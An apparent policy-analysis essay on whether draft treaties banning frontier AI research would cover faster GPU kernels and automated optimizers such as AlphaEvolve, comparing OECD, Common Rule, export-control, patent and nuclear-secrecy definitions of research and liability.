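Whether the November agreement would cover an efficiency gain depends on what "computational resources" means. If it means chip-hours, a fast enough algorithm could be covered. If it means operations, FlashAttention would not have been covered however fast it ran, because it recalculates some intermediate values instead of storing them and so performs slightly more operations in training than the ordinary method. Both readings have some support, since the agreement measures training in operations but clusters in operations per second.

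Such an algorithm might also fall under the wording on capabilities. For a text of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the full table of attention weights has 10 billion entries. At two bytes per entry, the table takes up 20 gigabytes, a quarter of an H100's memory, and a model computes many such tables. An algorithm that never stores the table makes it practical to train on much longer texts. A model that can handle longer texts can do more, but it is unclear whether that is a significant increase "toward superintelligent performance."

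The book treaty seems to both include and exclude a kernel that only runs a finished model. It restricts gains in the efficiency of "deployment, or use," which sounds like a description of such a kernel. But the gain has to come from an improvement to the methods used to create frontier models, and the definition excludes methods that "do not change the parameters of a trained model," such as prompting. This kernel doesn't change them either. The two passages are compatible if "deployment, or use" refers to changes in training or architecture that produce a model that runs more efficiently.

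The exemption for kernels "used only to run existing models" is fragile because it depends on how the operator uses a kernel, and the same code can often carry out the forward pass in training. A faster kernel for running models speeds up reinforcement learning, where a model spends much of its time generating attempts for the harness to score. Developers also use existing models to write training data, and data generation is on the book treaty's list.

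The November article covers only training methods, but its commentary mentions algorithms used in inference, which means running a trained model. According to MIRI, restrictions on training would leave people free to run existing models, but this doesn't settle whether they could work on making those models run more efficiently. The distinction matters because, according to Barnett, a model that takes 10,000 or more GPUs to train can run on a few, and a model able to automate AI research could make rapid progress through inference alone. A kernel that doubled such a model's speed would double the work it could do on a hidden cluster.

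The book treaty restricts "training methods optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware," which clearly includes a kernel tuned for a gaming card. The treaty lets anyone train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without oversight, but it would restrict work on a kernel that made such small runs faster on a home computer.

Scher and colleagues dropped the phrase about consumer hardware. Their agreement restricts methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds," which suggests a test of purpose. A hobbyist's kernel isn't written for that purpose, and it can't evade a limit on operations by performing the same operations faster. The clause on dramatic reductions might still cover it, depending on the baseline. If training on a card reaches only 2 percent utilization because nobody has written good kernels for it, raising this to 40 percent makes training 20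 times as fast, but this is no reduction compared with what an H100 can already do.

The narrower wording seems to sacrifice little safety here. A consumer card with a fifth of an H100's peak rate would need about 400 years to complete 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 percent utilization, and 160 years with perfect kernels. Better kernels alone can't make one such card dangerous, which would take methods that need far fewer operations.

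Some weather models rely on large matrix multiplications, so a faster kernel for them might also speed up AI training. The book treaty exempts certain training runs, such as those for medical technology, but its article on research has no exemptions for particular applications. A meteorologist's kernel would be a restricted improvement if it counts as a method used to create frontier models. That is doubtful before any AI developer adopts the kernel but hard to deny afterward, even if the meteorologist does nothing further.

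The November agreement permits and encourages "application-specific" AI research and names climate modeling as an example. A conventional weather simulation isn't AI research, so it hardly needs the exemption. Research that does need it must focus on a specific application and must not advance general cognitive capabilities. A kernel written for a harmless purpose could therefore still fail the second condition if it advanced those capabilities. In practice, the word "dramatically" would protect nearly all such kernels.

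### Many small gains

Many small speedups can compound into a large one. Seventy successive speedups of 1 percent would double the speed of training, since 1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2, and about 110 would triple it. A developer who found two a week would triple the speed in about 55 weeks, nearly the pace of the threefold annual drop in training FLOP that Scher and colleagues cite as one reason for restricting research.

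The word "dramatically" in the narrower text covers sudden jumps like the transformer but not gradual improvement. This is a serious problem because the drafters worry about gradual improvement too. They list it first among the risks of continued research, as the "fast grind" of algorithmic progress, and treat sudden jumps as a separate risk.

The agreement also doesn't specify what unit of improvement to measure. AVO kept 40 versions of its attention kernel over seven days. An official could treat these as 40 improvements, as one new kernel or as a week of research, but a single version is unlikely to count as dramatic. The article refers to "improvements" in the plural, so the Research Controls division could reasonably add up everything a project finds. It would be much harder to add up gains that dozens of companies find separately and publish, when each contributes 1 percent and none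 is aiming at the total.

The limits on chips would not prevent such work either. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide. The November agreement allows unmonitored clusters with the capacity of up to 16 H100s.

As a backstop, the agreement allows training runs above 10²² FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list, which the technical body maintains. A company could legally write a better kernel and still have to wait for approval before using it in a large run. But the agreement leaves unclear whether a kernel counts as a "technique." If it does, routine updates to a kernel library would need approval. Otherwise, companies could use small kernel gains in the largest permitted runs without approval. In either case, the list wouldn't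 constrain smaller runs or hidden ones.

How much this matters depends on the kind of gain. Kernels that perform the same operations faster can't raise utilization above 100 percent, and Scher and colleagues already assumed fairly good kernels when they drafted the limit. They calculated that 16 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilization would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Perfect kernels would shorten this to one year. Halving the permitted cluster to 8 H100s, which they mention as a possible revision, would restore the two years. The drawback is that they expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

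Small gains that reduce the number of operations are more worrying, because they have no known limit. The expert redesign of Muon cut the operations in one procedure by 22 percent. If that procedure accounts for 3 percent of a training run's operations, the redesign saves about 0.7 percent of the total. Officials would not call that dramatic, but it is algorithmic progress in the strict sense, and every later run can benefit. The narrower text leaves a gap for gains like this one, though it seems defensible for kernels that don't change the number of operations, at least to anyone who accepts the rest of the agreement.

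### The case for a broad rule

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a limit on computing power would not pause development, even if set below the amounts developers commonly use, because training data and algorithms would keep improving. How urgent this problem is depends on how fast they improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP would take a little over four years at the lowest rate and about 14 months at the highest.

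A government can later relax a rule that restricts too much, but if the rule restricts too little, it can't make people forget the methods they learn. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. This difference usually matters less for kernels, because a kernel loses much of its value when a new chip replaces the one it was written for. An agreement that also halted chip design would keep old kernels useful for much longer.

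Exempting kernels could also make a ban easier to evade. Scher and colleagues say they define AI broadly because a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers toward new paradigms outside the definition. Similarly, if a rule covered training algorithms but exempted kernels, a company would have an incentive to describe its work as kernel engineering, and redesigns like the one for Muon would make that description plausible.

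### The case for a narrow one

Almost any improvement to widely used software makes AI development slightly more efficient. A compiler update that sped up training by 0.1 percent would save about 42 minutes on a 29-day run. The book treaty's wording would cover that update if compilers count as a method of AI development, even though banks and hospitals may use the same compiler. The Research Controls division would face many trivial cases, and automated optimizers would add more.

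The drafters share some of this concern. Barnett wants restrictions narrowly targeted at research that increases general AI capabilities, so that people can keep the benefits of safer AI. Scher and colleagues hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI," though they accept that the rule may have to be fairly broad within the field. Scher warns that even well-meaning officials could harm permitted research by applying restrictions badly, and that others could misuse the enforcement powers for political repression. A vague rule makes both easier, because more people would be breaking it or unsure whether they were. It could also slow AI safety research, much of which consists of experiments that faster kernels make cheaper to run.

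A more fundamental objection is that no wording of a ban will stay effective for long. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that better algorithms will likely let people eventually build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, and that steering AI development may be more feasible than restricting it. Supporters of a ban can reply that this argument assumes the progress they propose to stop. That reply works only if the ban stops most of that progress, including the small steps, so it is much more convincing for the broad text than for the narrow one.

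Even the narrower text restricts the design of "more performant or more efficient AI chips", and the improvement doesn't have to be dramatic. Scher and colleagues justify this partly on the grounds that a data center with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same work and is easier to hide. A better kernel has a similar effect because the same work then needs fewer chips. AlphaEvolve has produced both a circuit design for Google's next AI chip and the tile-size rule for Gemini. The clause on chip design appears to cover the circuit if it makes the chip even slightly more efficient, but the tile-size rule remains unrestricted.

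## Whether running an optimizer counts as doing research

Even if a ban's wording covers a faster kernel, the company that found it could still argue that it did no research and only ran a tool. The drafts offer little guidance on that argument. The treaty that accompanies If Anyone Builds It defines sixteen terms, including "training run" and "AI hardware," but not "research." The November agreement lists kinds of restricted research without specifying what makes an activity research.

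Most items on both lists are results, such as "improvements" to training methods and "advancements" in chip fabrication. An official could argue that anyone who produces such a result, by any means, has done restricted research. But the November agreement restricts "only research" that meets its conditions, which suggests that an activity must be research before the list applies.

Scher and colleagues seem to think that software can do research. In their notes on monitoring chips, they give research toward superintelligence as an example of a dangerous task for an already trained model. They add that, as of August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem capable of contributing much to such research, but this was before AVO's seven-day search for attention kernels.

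### Three official definitions

The most detailed definition is in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), which governments use to compile statistics on research and development (R&D). The OECD is an organization of mostly wealthy countries. For an activity to count as R&D, it has to meet five criteria:

- Novel: it aims at findings that are new to the business and that its industry doesn't already use.
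- Creative: it pursues original ideas that aren't obvious, which rules out routine changes.
- Uncertain: nobody can determine the outcome, the cost or the time in advance.
- Systematic: someone plans and budgets the work and keeps records of the process and the result.
- Transferable: other people could use or reproduce the result.

The OECD treats "a human input" as inherent to creativity, one of its criteria for R&D, so a project that uses automated tools still needs a researcher to count as R&D.

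Most software development does not count as R&D under the OECD's definition. A software project qualifies only if completing it depends on a scientific or technological advance and its aim is to resolve an uncertainty systematically. The advance can be small, since the OECD accepts that progress in software is usually incremental. The OECD counts "more efficient algorithms based on new techniques" as R&D, but excludes routine debugging, customizing a product and building software with known methods.

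The US Common Rule protects people who take part in studies that the federal government conducts or supports. It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge," according to the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Hospitals often have to apply this test of purpose to projects that improve their own procedures, which resemble kernel tuning in that an institution measures its work and tries to do it better. According to guidance from the National Institutes of Health, *QAQI vs. Research* (2021), such a project may be research if it answers a question and is designed to produce knowledge that applies beyond the institution. Archived HHS guidance adds that a plan to publish doesn't turn an improvement project into research, and that a project can be research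 even if nobody intends to publish it.

US export rules define a narrower category, fundamental research. Research qualifies under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* only if researchers are free to publish their results and people in the field ordinarily publish results of that kind. The export rules don't apply to technology or software that comes out of such research, but this exemption ends if a company decides to keep the results proprietary. The idea goes back to the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), which contrasted fundamental research with proprietary research, industrial development, design, production and "product utilization." BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* repeat the contrast.

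A company would be wrong to cite this definition to defend its use of an optimizer as "product utilization." The definition separates open research from everything else, and proprietary research is still research. It would also make a poor model for a ban. The export rules do not restrict openly published work, while both drafts prohibit publishing Banned research because a published method is the hardest kind to contain.

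None of these definitions was written to decide whom to punish. If statisticians misclassify a few projects, the national total hardly changes, but under a ban each error could lead to an unjust penalty or a missed violation. Many countries also give tax relief for R&D, so companies now have a reason to describe ordinary programming as research, and a ban would give them a reason to do the opposite.

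Some companies already decline to report R&D costs separately. The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), draft guidance on applying the five criteria to software, quotes Amazon's explanation to the US financial regulator that it researches, develops and maintains products at the same time, and that "any dividing line" between these costs would be imprecise.

### Four activities

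The table applies the five criteria to four activities, ordered from most to least routine. The entries are judgments about typical cases. An activity must meet all five criteria to count as research.

| Criterion | Compiling with autotuning switched on | Running AlphaEvolve on a company's own training kernel | Asking a coding agent to make a program faster | Training a model to write kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
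| Novel | Fails | Usually passes | Usually fails | Passes if the training method is new |
| Creative | Fails | Doubtful | Fails | Passes if the training method is new |
| Uncertain | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Systematic | Fails | Passes | Usually fails | Passes |
| Transferable | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Compiling with autotuning is the easiest case to classify. When a factory that will assemble a new product by automatic welding adjusts the welding equipment for maximum speed and efficiency, the OECD's manual doesn't count the work as R&D. An autotuner adjusts tile sizes for much the same purpose, and the programmer knows beforehand that it will return one of the listed settings within an hour or so.

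Even routine use of an optimizer can count as R&D, depending on the project it serves. Under the OECD's software guidance, routine programming counts toward R&D if a research project needs it. A scientist who compiles a model to test a new training method is therefore doing part of an R&D project, while an engineer who uses the same command to start a production run isn't.

Whether using AlphaEvolve counts as research depends on how much the people contribute. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, say a customer has to supply a description of the problem, code that scores solutions, and a working program to start from. For the Gemini kernel, Google's engineers also kept some matrix shapes out of the search to test the result, which looks like designing an experiment. A customer who points the system at an existing program and its existing tests contributes much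 less, and might fail the creativity criterion even if the resulting kernel is equally good.

If the project does pass, the OECD would class it as experimental development, which includes systematic work to improve an existing process. It probably isn't research under the Common Rule, because its purpose is to speed up one company's training. It also isn't fundamental research under the export rules if the company keeps the kernel secret.

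A request to a general coding agent usually fails several criteria. The person has no budget or research plan, and most of the agent's changes, such as fusing two operations, are well known. The OECD's guidance cites a useful test from the British tax authority, which is whether a competent professional could readily deduce the solution. A competent professional could do so for most speedups of ordinary programs.

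Occasionally, an agent given an ordinary optimization request finds a better algorithm. The OECD looks at what a project set out to do, so a lucky discovery doesn't turn the request into R&D afterward. Two companies could therefore end up with the same kernel, one through research and the other without doing any. This is reasonable for statistics on spending, since the second company spent nothing on research. But a ban that used the same definition would have a serious gap, because it wouldn't cover the second company.

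Agents also make the systematic criterion less useful. Written plans and records used to be fair evidence that someone had organized a project. Many agents now write a plan before they start and log each version with its test result, so a one-line request can produce better records than a month of an engineer's work.

Training a model to write kernels has the strongest case for counting as research. The developers of Kevin-32B tried a method of crediting early attempts for later success, and they couldn't know in advance whether it would work. Such a project meets all five criteria. It is also research under the Common Rule's definition if the developers want to learn something about training in general, and it can be fundamental research if they are free to publish the result.

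A company that runs a published training recipe on its own kernels has a weaker claim to be doing R&D. The OECD regards most model engineering as experimental development at best. It also warns that automation may make the steps of machine learning routine, which could cast doubt on whether such projects count as R&D at all. If a ban used this definition, more thoroughly automated work would be more likely to fall outside the ban, even if automation also made the work more productive.

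The rules on training wouldn't close this gap. The book treaty's definition of a training run covers reinforcement learning, but developers can run anything below 10²² FLOP without oversight. A model with 32 billion parameters, the size of Kevin-32B, needs about 2 FLOP per parameter to generate each token and another 6 to learn from it:

8 × 32 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token.

The developer could therefore train on about 39 billion tokens before reaching the threshold. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is enough for nearly four million attempts at writing a kernel. For a project of this size, only the research rule could apply, so the definition of research matters.

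### Something new without a hypothesis

According to the OECD, R&D always aims at new findings based on original concepts or hypotheses. A kernel engineer usually has a hypothesis. She may suspect that the arithmetic units are waiting for data, so she writes a version of the kernel that fetches the next tile earlier, then times it. If it isn't faster, her explanation was probably wrong, and she has learned something about the chip.

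An automated search needs only a supply of variants and a way to score them. Suppose that one variant in a thousand is faster than the current best, and that nobody can tell which. After 3,000 independent attempts, the chance of having found at least one improvement is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

The selection rule keeps the faster kernel whether the reason for the change was right, wrong or absent. A superoptimizer, for example, can find an instruction sequence that no programmer has written just by enumerating sequences. The operator's only hypothesis is that the tool will find something faster, and confirming it doesn't explain anything about the kernel.

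Agents based on language models are harder to classify. AVO's agent chose what to look up and test, and dropped the ideas that didn't work. Most people would say that a human engineer who did this was testing hypotheses. Whether the agent also "holds" a hypothesis depends partly on what language models are, and a treaty body could not realistically wait for that question to be settled.

The OECD's definition of research requires a human researcher, which makes sense for surveys that count staff and spending. Scher and colleagues allow that a model's own activity may be research. A ban that used the OECD's requirement would exempt a search if no person had contributed an idea to it.

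### The argument that tool use is not research

A company that wanted to keep using optimizers under a ban could argue as follows:

1. Research adds to what people know, but when an optimizer finds a faster kernel, no person learns anything.
2. Research produces general knowledge, but the optimizer's output fits one chip and one matrix shape.
3. Compilers have always searched for faster code, and nobody calls compiling research.
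4. Running an optimizer is therefore ordinary use of a tool, and a ban on research doesn't apply to it.

Often nobody learns anything while an optimizer runs, and the engineer just sees that the new kernel is faster and installs it. But the OECD includes knowledge embodied in products and processes, and people can study the code later. An engineer can learn from Magellan's readable compiler rule but not from MLGO's neural network, so the argument that nobody learns from a run is stronger for MLGO than for Magellan.

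A more basic objection is that the drafters want to stop AI from becoming cheaper to develop and more capable, and a faster kernel shortens a training run whether or not anyone understands why it is faster. The company can reply that the drafters chose the word "research" and attached penalties to it, and that courts tend to read penal rules narrowly. That is a good argument in court, but it mainly gives the drafters a reason to choose a different word.

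The claim that a result applies to only one chip and one shape fits an autotuner's settings well. It also fits AlphaEvolve's edits to compiled attention code, which benefit a single program in one configuration. But AlphaEvolve's tile-size rule for Gemini worked on shapes the search had not used, and AVO adapted its finished attention kernel to a related operation in half an hour.

Even a narrow result can matter a great deal. The Common Rule includes a test of generality to separate studies from the everyday work of a hospital or an agency. An AI developer has less need for general results, because it may have 10,000 copies of the same chip running the same few operations for weeks.

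A compiler that chooses among known transformations is a weak precedent for a system that can find a new algorithm. ATLAS was timing block sizes in the 1990s, and the people who installed it weren't doing linear algebra research. But programmers had written every version that ATLAS could choose from. AlphaEvolve can produce versions that people hadn't thought of, as it did with its new method for multiplying 4×4 matrices.

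The comparison also leaves out the people who build compilers. The OECD gives new programming languages and program generators as examples of applied research, so building such a tool can be research even though using it isn't. Optimizers blur this distinction because using one can improve another tool. For example, Google's engineers used AlphaEvolve to improve LLVM's inlining rules, which benefits everyone who compiles with the new rules.

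All three premises are true of autotuners, and the conclusion seems right for them. For AlphaEvolve, whether the premise about learning is true depends on what the search produces and whether anyone reads it, the premise about narrowness is sometimes false, and the comparison with compilers holds only if the operator restricts the search to settings. The argument therefore can't exempt all optimizers.

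### If every search for efficiency were research

The opposite view is that any search for a more efficient way to train AI is research, whether a person or a program does it. This definition has the advantage of requiring no theory of hypotheses or creativity. It would also keep a company from escaping the ban by replacing its engineers with agents, and it would treat the two companies that arrived at the same kernel alike.

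If running an optimizer counted as research, everyday compilation would count too. Whenever a programmer compiles a model for a new shape, an autotuner runs experiments on the chip to search for efficient code. Scher and colleagues put the attendance of top AI conferences at about 70,000. If each attendee compiled a model with autotuning ten times a day, that would make 700,000 research projects a day, and nearly all of them would produce no finding worth writing down.

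Compilers search even without an autotuner. They compare possible instructions, storage locations and orders of work, usually by estimating how fast each choice would run instead of timing it. Restrictions on every such search would ban or monitor the normal way of turning a program into something a chip can run. The alternative, compiling without optimization, could make permitted AI services many times slower, and Scher and colleagues want people to keep those services.

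Limiting the rule to large gains doesn't work well either, because an autotuner can produce a large gain when the default settings are bad. If a kernel runs at 5 percent of a chip's peak with one tile size and at 50 percent with another, the search makes it ten times as fast without revealing anything new to a kernel engineer.

A better fix is to exempt searches among options that people wrote down beforehand. That would protect ordinary compilation and still cover most evolutionary coding agents and open-ended agents. It would also give up the original claim, since some searches for efficiency would no longer count as research. Whether a search counted would then depend on how far it can depart from what people already know, which is close to the OECD's novelty criterion without its requirement for a human researcher.

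Some cases would remain hard to classify. People wrote the general rules that Ansor uses to build loop structures, but not the millions of schedules that follow from them. Treating Ansor as a compiler still seems reasonable, because its schedules all carry out the same computation. A coding agent may spend most of a run choosing block sizes and then rewrite the algorithm near the end, so nobody could classify that run from the request alone.

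### Factoring RSA numbers

The same kind of work also serves purposes unrelated to AI. RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can factor a very large number into its two prime factors. Cryptographers measure how large a key an attacker could break by trying to factor a set of published challenge numbers. In 2020, researchers set a record by factoring one that was 829 bits long.

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to adapt open-source factoring software to GPUs, then runs the program on idle machines to factor an 896-bit number. By the standard estimate for the number field sieve, the fastest known method for ordinary computers, an 896-bit number takes six to seven times as much work as an 829-bit one. If the program succeeded, its success would probably come more from fast code and available chips than from new mathematics.

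It is unclear whether adapting the program would be research. Under the OECD's rules, putting existing software to a new use isn't an advance in itself, and neither is building software with known methods. But the engineer couldn't be sure beforehand that the adapted program would be fast enough, and a new technique that made it fast enough could count as an advance. The practical importance of the result doesn't settle the question, because a program that could break RSA keys still in use would be just as dangerous if writing it took only routine engineering.

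Neither draft treaty appears to cover factoring, because it isn't a method for training AI. But a rule against using agents to speed up GPU code would cover factoring, along with much other work. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria offer AlphaEvolve to companies that want to plan delivery routes, simulate molecules, model financial risk or balance the load on power grids.

In all of these cases, an agent edits a program, compiles it, checks the output and measures the speed, just as it would with a kernel for training a language model. An official who classified this activity as research or as tool use would still need to know what each program computes and where people will use it to determine which ones make AI cheaper to develop. A fast routine for factoring large integers probably has little use in training, but people could use a fast matrix multiplication routine for both molecular simulations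 and language models.

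## Who answers for a gain that software found

Suppose an evolutionary coding agent finds a much faster training kernel in a country where a treaty has banned that kind of research. The company that ran the agent could defend itself like this:

1. The rule forbids people to do banned research.
2. A program made this discovery, and no person did.
3. So nobody broke the rule.

The company needs this defense only if officials have decided that running the agent was research, so a company that uses it is accepting that research took place while denying that anyone did it.

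### Whom the drafts bind

Both draft treaties bind states rather than people. Under the November agreement, a state must not conduct Banned research itself and must prohibit and prevent it "by any entity within its jurisdiction." A state that outlawed kernel research by engineers but let companies run optimizers for the same purpose would prevent little of that research, despite the prohibition. The opening article of the treaty that accompanies If Anyone Builds It is broader. States must not "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI," and an activity can do that whether a person or a program carries it out.

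Both draft treaties leave it to states to punish individuals, though. Each state must set up an agency that penalizes "domestic researchers and organizations" and pass whatever laws the agency needs. Scher notes that the agreement leaves the details of enforcement open and that penalties could plausibly include prison. So the gap could still appear in national law if a legislature banned "research" and a court decided that the word requires a human researcher.

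Even then, the state would have broken a rule by failing to prevent the research. Under the book treaty, any other state could complain, and the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's Executive Council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The government would then have good reason to close the gap, but it probably couldn't punish the company that had already used the gap.

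Google's engineers set up the search in which AlphaEvolve found a tile-size rule for Gemini, and they installed the result. Nobody at Google wrote the rule, so in a narrow sense no person made the discovery. But someone who sets an automatic press to print banknotes has counterfeited them, even if he never touches the paper. The comparison works whenever the operator wanted the kind of result that the program produced. It is much weaker when the operator wanted something else, as in most of the hard cases.

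Holding operators responsible also matters in practice, because an optimizer doesn't fear punishment. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort in frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. The guess depends on people and investors fearing punishment. Scher also expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement starts. If operators could blame the software, the penalties would deter only the shrinking part of the work that people still do themselves.

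### Helping with banned research

Both drafts also forbid states to "assist, encourage, or share" Banned research. The examples include funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing and "providing controlled tools or chips." Scher and colleagues made the list long because a company in one country might hire someone in another who operates chips in a third. Optimizer runs are often spread across countries in the same way, with a language model in place of the employee.

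The clause on assisting banned research would cover many operators who escaped the main ban. If a court held that only the software had done the research, the operator would still have paid for it and usually supervised it. But the clause would cover them only if software can do research under the law's definition. If research requires a human researcher, as in the OECD's definition, there was no banned research to assist, and the company's defense succeeds against both the ban and the clause.

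For the company that supplies the model, the important term is "controlled tools," which the book treaty doesn't define. It can hardly cover every model that can write a kernel, because Scher expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to keep serving their existing models under an agreement. Scher also discusses letting chips run only approved models, and a model that failed to get approval would be an obvious candidate for a controlled tool. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can read requests and answers. Many already screen them for forbidden uses, and Scher thinks adding AI research to those uses would be fairly easy.

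The cloud provider is "hosting" the search, but it often knows only that a customer has rented some GPUs. It might have to learn more under the November agreement, which may require operators of large chip clusters to declare what their chips are used for. Someone who searches for kernels on a few of their own GPUs doesn't need a cloud provider.

The developer of an open-source optimizer has the least control, because anyone can download the program and it can't be taken back. Publishing it before a treaty exists can't violate the treaty, but each later update might count as providing a controlled tool. States have tried to control a category of software before. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, added "intrusion software" to their list. Scher considers that addition the closest precedent for multilateral export controls of this kind.

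How much these three would have to worry depends on whether liability requires knowledge or intent, which the clause doesn't mention. That omission is normal for a duty on states, but a legislature turning the clause into criminal law would have to choose a standard. US copyright law now has a lenient one. In March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for the internet provider Cox, which Sony had sued over piracy by Cox's customers. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a company is now liable for a user's infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing that some customers will infringe isn't enough. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says a service counts as tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

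The table applies three possible standards to a search for a banned kernel.

| Who helped | Any help is enough | The helper must know of the search | The helper must encourage it or offer a service tailored to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Liable | Liable if its screening or a warning revealed the search | Not liable |
| Cloud provider | Liable | Usually liable only after a warning | Not liable |
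| Open-source author | Liable | Rarely liable | Liable only for promoting banned uses or for a tool with no real lawful use |

Copyright owners can collect damages afterward, but the drafters of these treaties fear a harm that nobody could undo, so they would have little reason to accept the right-hand column. Liability for any help at all goes too far the other way, because cloud companies would have to answer for things their customers hid from them, and some would probably stop renting out GPUs. Requiring knowledge is the most reasonable of the three, but it gives companies a reason not to look. A legislature could address that by requiring model suppliers to screen requests, since they can see the most.

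### Patents and the missing inventor

Stephen Thaler, who develops AI systems, applied for two US patents in 2019 and named a program called DABUS as the only inventor. He said he had not contributed to the conception of either invention. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the patent office's refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual," which the court interpreted to mean a human being.

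The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the patent office's current policy, describes AI systems as "instruments used by human inventors" and compares them to laboratory equipment. This supports the case against the company's defense, because an operator shouldn't be able to blame a discovery on an optimizer any more than a chemist can blame one on a microscope.

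The comparison to an instrument fails on inventorship, because using the instrument doesn't make someone the inventor. The inventor has to conceive the invention, which according to the USPTO means having a particular solution in mind, "not just a general goal or research plan." Most people who run an evolutionary search have a goal and a test but don't know what the winning kernel will look like. They would often fail this standard, in which case the kernel would have no inventor.

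That does limited harm in patent law, where the usual consequence is that nobody gets a patent, but in a ban it would leave nobody responsible. A legislature that copied the standard would also reward operators for thinking as little as possible about what their software does.

The rules on patent infringement are a better model. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit has noted that they apply to "whoever" infringes, a word that includes corporations. A company that uses a patented method infringes even if it has never heard of the patent, and nobody has to work out who conceived the company's version. But patents are public, so a careful company can look up what it may not do. It could not check a ban on kernels the same way, because a government could hardly publish the banned code.

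### Rules that attach to the result

Under the "deemed export" rule in US export controls, as Scher and colleagues describe it, a US company needs a license before it shares controlled technology with a foreign person, even inside the United States. Whether the company needs a license depends on the technology and the recipient, so the rule treats a kernel written by an agent the same as one written by an engineer. Governments have also applied such rules to mathematics and software. Until 1996, the United States classed cryptographic techniques as a "defense article."

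Export controls show that a law can restrict a result without identifying its author. But they restrict sharing, while the drafts are meant to stop the research. A developer that finds a faster kernel, keeps it secret and uses it in the United States with American staff has not exported it.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 comes closer, because it lets the government forbid an inventor to disclose an invention or, according to Scher and colleagues, even to use it. But these secrecy orders apply to patent applications. An operator who didn't conceive the kernel can't properly apply for a patent, and a company that wants to keep its kernels secret has no reason to apply.

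The closest match is the "born secret" doctrine for nuclear information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data on making atomic weapons. The current rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), apply to any person or company that "generates" information that might be Restricted Data. That word fits an operator well, because someone who runs a program can generate information without conceiving it. New information that meets the definition is presumed classified, however it arose, until an official decides otherwise. Scher and colleagues note that private companies can create such information by accident.

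The "born secret" doctrine is less automatic than its name suggests. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information from private work done without a government contract, and only in writing. That may be manageable for bomb designs, which are rare. But the first AI CUDA Engineer produced 17,481 kernels that its harness counted as correct. An official who spent ten minutes on each, eight hours a day, would need 364 working days to review them. If a similar rule covered kernels, automated screening would have to remove nearly all of them first.

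The Code of Federal Regulations presumes that mathematics and engineering, which make up most kernel work, are unclassified. A bomb design is also of little use without uranium or plutonium, whereas anyone with a suitable GPU can run a kernel. American courts have not settled whether the doctrine is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on it.

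### Discoveries by accident

Both drafts require each state to build "secure infrastructure for reporting and containment of inadvertent discoveries" that meet the conditions for restricted research. This clause is hard to reconcile with the company's defense, because if a result could be restricted only when someone set out to find it, there would be no inadvertent discoveries to report. The drafters evidently thought a result could be dangerous, and subject to the treaty, regardless of intent.

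That doesn't mean everyone who makes such a discovery should be punished. Elsewhere the book treaty does take aims into account. It allows states to sabotage or even attack AI facilities as a last resort, but only to stop activities "aimed at" superintelligence. The treaty automatically presumes that unauthorized AI development has this aim if it breaks the limits on training. It doesn't presume this about research, so a kernel that someone found by accident shouldn't expose a country to attack.

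Not every surprising gain is "inadvertent," though. A company that uses AlphaEvolve to optimize its own training kernel doesn't know what the system will find, but it is looking for a faster kernel. A gain is inadvertent only if the operator asked for something else and had no particular reason to expect a restricted result.

Companies could abuse even this narrow reading by keeping their instructions vague. If a company ran 1,000 cost-cutting jobs a year, and each had a 1 in 200 chance of producing a restricted kernel, it would expect about five restricted kernels a year. After several years of this, the company couldn't claim that the total was unexpected, even if each kernel was an accident.

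Scher proposes that high-risk organizations register their research plans in advance, mainly so that nobody does restricted research by accident. Registration would also make violations harder to excuse afterward. It would do little about vague requests, since a reviewer who reads a plan to cut computing costs would learn almost nothing about the kernels that might result. Many of the organizations that make such requests wouldn't be high-risk, so they wouldn't have to register.

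### The hospital's computing bill

Suppose a hospital rents eight H100s and runs them around the clock to train models that read scans. It tells a coding agent to cut the bill. The agent sees that matrix multiplication takes up most of the time and, after a long search, finds a method that needs half as many operations. The method also works for language models.

The hospital's training time falls by 40 percent, which saves about 28,000 chip-hours a year. A similar saving would let someone with a hidden cluster of 16 H100s finish a five-year training run in three years. This example assumes that officials would call this a dramatic reduction and would have banned research into the method. The hospital's medical purpose wouldn't exempt the research, because the method also makes general-purpose AI cheaper.

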